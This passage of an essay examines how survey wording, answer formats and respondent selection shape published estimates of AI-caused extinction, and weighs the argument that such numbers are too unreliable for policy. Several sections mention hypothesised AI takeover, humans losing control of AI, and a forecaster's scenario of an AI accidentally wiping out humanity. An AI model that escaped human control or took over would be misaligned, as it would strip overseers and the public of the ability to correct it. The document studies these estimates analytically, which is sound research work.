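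An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If the other format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, their estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000. The institute said it was working on a study of low probabilities, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two formats among experts or superforecasters.

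The tournament's data give some indirect evidence of how the percentage format affected answers. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%. The percentage format clearly did not stop the most sceptical participants from giving tiny numbers, but it is less clear what the people who wrote 1% would have answered if asked for a "1 in X" chance.

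### Four questions for AI researchers

Most headlines about AI researchers' views on extinction come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 people replied.

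Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received, at random, one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

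| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

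The question about losing control has the highest median, although it covers only part of what the question above it covers. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the shares of respondents who answered at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, and chance could produce that gap between two random groups. The median doubles because people answer in round numbers. When nearly half say 10% or more, a few extra high answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

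A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. Five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, close to the results for the second question in the table (5% and 16.2%). The mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, even though that question assumed the technology would exist, which should raise the estimate if anything. It also required five probabilities to add up to 100%, which may have held the highest answers down.

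The survey question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give a probability of extinction alone. News reports usually left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The researchers' answers about dates were much more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when every occupation could be automated, which sound almost the same. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Their answers also depended on whether the survey gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year. The estimated wait for machines that can do every task was 34 years with the first version and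 17 with the second.

The median estimates of extinction risk look stable by comparison, and AI Impacts cites this as a strength. But all four questions asked for percentages. The similar medians show that modest changes in the questions' content made little difference, but not how answers would have changed if respondents had been asked for odds of "1 in X".

### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, about two points higher than in 2023.

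The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. Across the three direct questions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023 when that year's shares are weighted by the number of answers. The increase of four to five points is more than chance would usually produce, but the response rate had also fallen from 15% to 10%, and a change in who replied could account for it.

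AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. The two results are compatible, because somebody can think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and still worry more often about disinformation or jobs.

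### Who answers and who doesn't

A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for bias. Suppose that nobody who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given a probability of 10% or more. The 47% who did so on the general question would then represent only

0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 7%

of everyone invited. If all the people who ignored it would have given at least 10%, the share would be 92%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who did not reply.

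Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think the bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few quit when extinction came up. Even if the missing and skipped answers had all come from the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%. Women replied less often than average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would lower the result.

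Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong interest in extinction, and their median was also 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the overall 5% median to worried specialists being more likely to respond.

The same result also makes it unclear what the 5% means. The "very little" option gave the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who can't remember thinking about the question can hardly have worked out a probability. They may have chosen 5% because it looks small, as the college graduates may have done. AI Impacts lists this as a known objection and suggests that people might really have in mind a chance such as 0.01% or 0.000001%.

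*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 AI models from 33 developers the general question. Their answer matches the surveyed researchers' latest median, but the models learned from text in which such estimates are common, so their agreement is probably not independent support for the number.

Surveys by other teams show that results can differ between samples. In a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023. Differences between fields can be larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields gave existential catastrophe a probability of around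 20%, while technical researchers gave it around 7%. It warns that people who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

Selection can also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. People who think building AI is likely to end in disaster have a good reason to choose another career, and those who do are not invited to take the surveys.

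### Forecasts with a condition attached

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two possible futures: a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

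| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

These figures are for mass death, not extinction or disempowerment. Experts on the panel disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first, as Carlsmith did in his argument with Soares.

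Estimates are much higher when the question sets a lower threshold for harm. For an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts here, although in the tournament they had given lower estimates than experts for extinction caused by AI. They seem to expect AI to do serious harm but to doubt that the harm will become extreme.

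Studies use the word "catastrophic" for outcomes of very different severity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses it for more than 800 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. Its examples of such an outcome are more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial losses need not involve any deaths.

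### A share of votes reported as a probability

Getting a single forecast from the table above also requires knowing how likely slow and rapid progress are. An earlier round of the panel seemed to provide those probabilities. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between.

In December 2030, the institute plans to ask panel members which of the three descriptions comes closest to reality, since none may match exactly. It had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one. Their answers are predicted vote shares, which can differ from the probability that each description will be chosen as the closest. For example, somebody who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that the candidate is almost certain to win the election.

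An answer's expected vote share can't be converted into the probability that it will be the most popular answer. For example, one expert might be sure that in 2030, 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the others will choose "moderate". Another might be sure that the whole panel will agree, and see a 23% chance that it agrees on "rapid". Both give "rapid" an expected vote share of 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that it will be the most popular answer, while the second thinks there is a 23% chance.

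Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The forecasts of catastrophe did not change, but there are no longer obvious weights for combining them. An overall figure for 2100 would probably lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely the reader thinks rapid progress is.

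A median probability can also be mistaken for a share of respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability that experts in the 2016 survey gave to an extremely catastrophic outcome was 5%. Astral Codex Ten's article says instead that 5% of the experts "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The median could be 5% even if none of them predicted it.

### Audiences who chose the subject

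The highest medians of 2026 come from people who had sought out the subject. In February, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

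The question did not mention AI, so it covered every cause. Respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

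A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected, but thought many had answered before reading the essays.

The AI Impacts survey suggests how much selection alone could raise a median estimate. In the 2024 round, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, so about half of the more worried half gave 25% or more. A meeting that drew researchers at random from that half would have a median of about 25%, the same as the summit's, even if its members knew nothing that the others didn't. The questions differ, and the people at the summit may well have learned things that justify their concern, but the higher median isn't evidence of this, since selection could also produce it.

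A series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research has a similar limitation. Palisade says it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report on the series, quotes current and former employees of AI companies who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, in one case at about 50%.

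*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after hearing the case for alarm at a Harvard University event in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, a critic of Carlsmith's report, and the event concerned a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question came from the AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". It set no end date.

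The median rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, so any rise in the median had to be at least one whole range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Most of the gap between the audience's estimates and the researchers' 5% in 2023 therefore existed before Soares spoke. People who go to an evening event with that title are probably more worried than average, and assuming that nobody restrains the companies should raise anyone's estimate. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same answers as those who didn't. Afterwards, 60% of those with a little knowledge raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social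 pressure to report more concern, although the survey was anonymous.

The ranges also prevented sceptics from specifying very low probabilities. The lowest range was "under 5%", which the analysis counted as 2.5%. If someone had agreed with the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million, their answer would have been averaged in as a number 750,000 times higher.

### How much of the variation is real disagreement

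The groups' medians answer different questions, which is reason enough not to rank the groups by them.

| Group | Outcome | Condition | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US college graduates | Extinction from any cause | None | By 2100 | 5%, or 1 in 15 million |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | None | No end date | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, related to AI | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | By 2100 | 2% or 10% |
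| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | None | By 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | AI companies largely unimpeded | No end date | 50% before, 70% after |

No survey changed only one thing at a time, so the variation can only be roughly divided among its causes. Within the percentage format, rewording the question about extinction or disempowerment changed the AI researchers' median by a factor of two at most. Choosing people who were already concerned could explain the whole difference between the researchers' 10% and the summit's 25%. The Harvard survey combined selection, the assumption about companies and fixed ranges, and its median before the event was five times the researchers' 10%. The answer format could matter far more than any of these, but only the survey of college graduates measured its effect.

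Respondents' profession seems to affect their answers much less than their prior concern does. In the panel's first three rounds, which mostly asked about progress and its effects, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

Real disagreement is easier to see between individuals than between groups. In the 2023 collaboration, the two sides answered the same question, and their final medians differed by a factor of more than 150. Wording can't explain that gap, but it doesn't show how common such gaps are, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed. The tournament's answers ranged even more widely, from 1 in a million to 37%, although everyone had the same question and months to think.

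Some of that range may still come from differences in how people express their beliefs as numbers. Two people who both think extinction very unlikely may write 1% and 0.001%, and the college graduates' answers seem to have differed in this way from one survey to the next. This explanation is much less plausible for an answer of 37%.

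## The case against using AI extinction probabilities in policy

Figures that vary this much with the wording and the audience may be of little use to a government. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on them at all. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies, and they accept that a unique event can have a probability. But they argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, and that people trust a number more than a vague worry even when the number is a guess.

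### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible sources for an estimate such as a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone. The first is induction, which means counting how often similar things have happened. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they count. The second is deduction from a trusted model, as with the odds in a card game. The third, if neither of these is available, is the forecaster's own judgement.

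Critics of these probabilities think induction fails for AI because nothing in the past is similar enough. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. The critics think deduction also fails, because nobody has a theory of technological progress and government from which to calculate the risk. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address the loss of control.

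The estimates therefore rest on judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cools the Earth because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

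Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception, asteroid impact, because it is a purely physical process with thousands of small cases to extrapolate from. But even asteroid estimates involve more judgement than they suggest, because changing the assumed size of a lethal asteroid alone changed the extinction estimate by a factor of up to 3,000. They say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, but they don't say how much judgement an estimate can contain before a government should ignore it.

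### Reference classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes anyway. He asked which groups of past events the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and how often events in each group had ended in something like extinction. The table gives his results for the first fifty years after such AI arrives.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
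|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species far more capable than existing ones | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
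| Other alleged extinction threats, such as supernovae | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

His estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a nearly 1,700-fold difference, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

The choices continue inside each class. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the second row depends on how many inventions one counts and what one assumed beforehand. With the starting assumption that Freitas-Groff used, the estimate after *n* harmless inventions is

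0.5 / (*n* + 1)

This rule gives his lowest figure, 0.61%, for 81 inventions. His highest figure corresponds to about seven, apparently because he also grouped the inventions into categories. The rule that Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms of nuclear attack, 1/(*n* + 2), would roughly double both figures, so the same history can produce four different estimates.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, expects people to adjust his figures, and acknowledges the complaint that each side can keep citing its own preferred reference class. He still thinks the exercise is useful because it shows which comparisons a person has to rely on to reach a given estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can't base that figure on supernovae and asteroids. They have to think that the arrival of superhuman AI resembles the arrival of humans among large mammals, many of which then died out. Knowing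 this makes the disagreement easier to discuss, but it does not give governments a probability to use in policy.

A large reference class can also produce an unreliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller.

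Narayanan and Kapoor use a reference class of their own when they compare AI with electricity and the industrial revolutions. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the changes to take decades, not months or years. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move too quickly from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. They could answer that they draw only qualitative lessons from history, not probabilities. But a qualitative lesson can affect policy as much as a probability can, because a government that expects decades of warning will choose different policies from one that expects two years.

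### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than private forecasters, who don't have to explain their estimates because other people can ignore them. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open models, AI systems that anyone can download and modify. The restriction would harm the people and companies that benefit from such models, and the government would have to explain its reasons to them.

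This argument applies even if the figures are right. If a forecaster with a perfect record couldn't explain a 10% estimate, a minister would still have no explanation to give the public.

A commenter on the essay asked what a government should do if many national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at 5%. No theory or close precedent would support that figure either, yet ignoring it would be foolish. The best answer available to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the specialists could describe what had alarmed them, such as troop movements or a change in military orders. The government would then act on those reasons and treat the 5% as a summary of them. People who worry about AI can also give reasons, as Carlsmith did at length. Under this standard, a government could consider those reasons but could not use a probability in place of them.

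The principle also leaves open who has to justify their actions. In the Brookhaven case, Kent objected that the people running the experiment had decided for everyone else what risk was acceptable. On his view, a company owes the public an explanation before it starts building a possibly dangerous system, just as a government owes the company one before it intervenes. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, and for that reason their essay doesn't address the possibility that estimates are too low. Their position is defensible as a rule for political argument, but it doesn't help determine the size of the danger.

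The argument came up in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how he and several members of Congress objected that the bill addressed harms nobody had yet observed. It groups Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* with these objections, quoting its claim that estimating the risk from human-level AI is "not meaningful". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that some opponents of the bill were companies protecting their interests. Many others, in their experience, thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

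It is hard to require observed harm before acting when the risk is extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late to act.

### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record does little to support an estimate the forecaster can't explain. They use a calculation to show that records reveal almost nothing about how well someone judges very unlikely events.

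Suppose that forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1%. They forecast different sets of events, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. G's caution then affects only one question in a hundred, and changes those answers by less than a percentage point. F deserves the better score, but the difference is tiny compared with the luck in the results. If *ε* is the lowest probability that G will report, the number of questions needed to tell them apart is roughly

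1/*ε*⁴ = 10⁸ with the logarithmic score, and 1/*ε*⁶ = 10¹² with the Brier score

where *ε* is 0.01. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Nobody will ever answer a hundred million forecasting questions, let alone a trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

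The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and much of the gap between their scores comes from whose questions happened to be harder. If they answered the same questions, that noise would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would help distinguish F from G, because the two give identical answers to every question with a true probability above 1%.

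It is therefore much more efficient to ask only about rare events, and the test then needs neither a second forecaster nor a scoring rule. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so 300 questions already provide fair evidence that the forecasts are too high. G would be harder to catch than this suggests, because half of the rare events in the example have a true probability above 0.5%, and for those G is wrong by less than a factor of two. But Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million. Three hundred events that unlikely would almost certainly all fail to happen, and the error would show.

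The test becomes much harder as the forecasts get smaller.

| Probability given to each event | Forecasts needed, with no event happening, before the result has only a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters on extinction from AI) | about 790 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 30 million (college graduates asked for odds) | about 90 million |

A forecasting site could collect 300 suitable questions, such as whether particular banks will fail or particular airlines will have a fatal crash within a year, but it could not collect 90 million. The events must also be largely independent, and bank failures might not be, since one financial crisis could bring down many banks. The 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025 would be far too few even if they had all concerned rare events.

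Researchers can therefore detect a general tendency to overestimate small risks, at least down to about one in a thousand, but the result may not carry over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at forecasting elections has no clear connection with it. Similarly, someone who did well on banks and airlines would have shown that they don't habitually inflate small risks. That would remove one reason to distrust their 1% estimate for AI, but it wouldn't show that they know anything about AI.

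### Pressures on the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy to believe that AI might end it. They say that a high "p(doom)", or estimated probability of catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Election results would soon expose such a bias in election forecasts, but extinction forecasts have no comparable results to check them against. The surveys of AI researchers give only mixed support for the idea that worried people are more likely to answer.

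Scoring can also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range she has in mind. The penalty is milder for answers above zero. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who reports 0.01% loses an average of 0.036 points per question. If the true probability is 0.01%, one who reports 1% loses 0.009. Understating therefore loses about four times as many points as overstating, which gives forecasters a real but not overwhelming incentive to report high.

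In a footnote, they describe the incentive more exactly, as a reason to report the mean of the values that seem possible. Someone who finds 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% equally likely should report 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. The mean is usually the right figure for making a decision, as in the earlier example with six independent steps, even though it looks inflated.

titotal describes a habit that really does inflate small risks, and calls it "humility bias". A man who knows nothing about volcanoes has to give the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a major eruption in the next fifty years. He feels that 1% would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his modest answer 700 times too high. A wrong guess about the population of Tanzania could hardly be that far out, because people know roughly how large countries can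 be. Nothing similar limits a guess about extinction.

According to titotal, other habits lower the figures, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present and wanting to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive than the reasons for overestimation. They also say that anyone who must choose between the superforecasters and the AI experts should trust the superforecasters, because earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. The tournament's results in 2025 weaken the case for that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

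### Who makes the estimates

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the whole field that produces these estimates. They say it grew out of three beliefs, and that few people hold all three. Transhumanists want technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Total utilitarians think that a larger number of happy lives makes a better world, whoever lives them. Strong longtermists think that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of their money.

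These values can enter an estimate through the definition of the risk. Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk counts it as a catastrophe if humanity never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new inventions would qualify. Two people who thought such a future likely could report very different risks if only one of them would be content with it. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the likelihood of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. This would remove the problem from extinction estimates, but not from existential risk estimates like Ord's.

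The makeup of the field doesn't show whether its estimates are too high or too low, and critics disagree about whether its outlook produces too much caution about AI or too little. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that inflated estimates will lead governments to restrict AI needlessly. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for calling AI the greatest risk but recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping its development.

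A wider range of participants would help more in deciding which risks are worth taking than in estimating how likely those risks are. Citizens are entitled to make that decision, and Cremer and Kemp want organised public deliberation about it. But citizens are not obviously better placed to estimate probabilities. The surveyed college graduates' estimates of extinction, for example, depended enormously on how the question was asked.

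Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar criticism of news coverage in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on television. According to the article, hardly anyone asked where the figure came from, because people assumed that those who build the technology must know best. Builders know some things that outsiders don't, particularly about how their systems behave in tests. But an extinction estimate also depends on how governments would respond and whether anyone could survive, and building AI gives no special insight into either.

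### What a number can still do

In a personal reply to the 2024 essay, a product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, argued that everyone makes claims about the future and that words are a worse way to express them than numbers. In one study, 23 NATO officers attached widely varying probabilities to phrases such as "probable" and "little chance". Narayanan and Kapoor use such a word when they recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible".

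Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers when it suits them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist. The implied threshold of about 0.015% conveys their view more clearly than an adjective would. But they tell the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, and Khan's remark does show that.

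The Metaculus reply illustrates the benefits of numbers with two hypothetical people who put the risk from AI at one in a million and at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand, and the worried person raises theirs to 10.2%. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a present risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claimed. The mistake is visible only because the example uses numbers, but it also shows that someone who works in forecasting can handle a tiny probability carelessly.

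The same reply cites Metaculus's forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while at least two news outlets published articles arguing that Russia would not, or probably would not, invade. This is a good reason to use forecasts for wars that may be weeks away, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

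Defenders of subjective probabilities also point to financial markets, which show that institutions can use guesses about events that happen at most once. A company's share price reflects investors' guesses about whether it will go bankrupt, and other people act on that price. But investors can study thousands of other companies that have failed, and they lose money if they guess badly. Extinction forecasters have no comparable cases to study and no similar penalty for guessing badly, and nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would go extinct.

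A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that even a reliable overall probability would not show a government how much a policy would change the risk, because it already includes a guess about what governments will do. Someone who is sure that astronomers would find and deflect any dangerous asteroid might put the risk near zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to look for asteroids. An analyst can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody intervened, but this is harder for AI, because the risk comes from human activity and companies make their systems more controllable simply because customers want that. One person may say 5% because AI seems fairly safe, and another because they expect strict laws, and the two would give a government opposite advice.

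Stating the condition behind an estimate helps a government know which situation it applies to. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes that people will do better than that. His figure is as much a judgement as any other, and it concerns takeover, which need not mean extinction.

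Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have proposed that forecasters report their confidence alongside the probability. Their proposal has three dimensions, which are how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how far new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasts do badly on the first two.

Two forecasts of 2% show why it helps to report confidence alongside a probability. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They had good evidence that left little room for reasonable disagreement, and further measurements would settle the matter. In 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow. Informed people disagree widely about this risk because the evidence is thin, and nobody can name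 an observation that would settle it. A government told only "2%" would have no reason to treat the two forecasts differently. Reporting confidence as well would meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false precision, though not their demand for reasons that citizens can examine.

### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They support forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, because those events are less unusual and a good forecasting record on them is informative. But it is hard to choose a milestone that matters. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

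Narayanan and Kapoor have since concentrated on what governments should do without a probability estimate. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute repeats that AI risk probabilities have no real foundation, and adds that the effects of policies are just as uncertain. It recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its source. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and more research on risks. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the institute in May 2026, defends this approach and opposes measures such as limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the earlier argument, and *At a glance*, a guide to their own work, still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational pieces.

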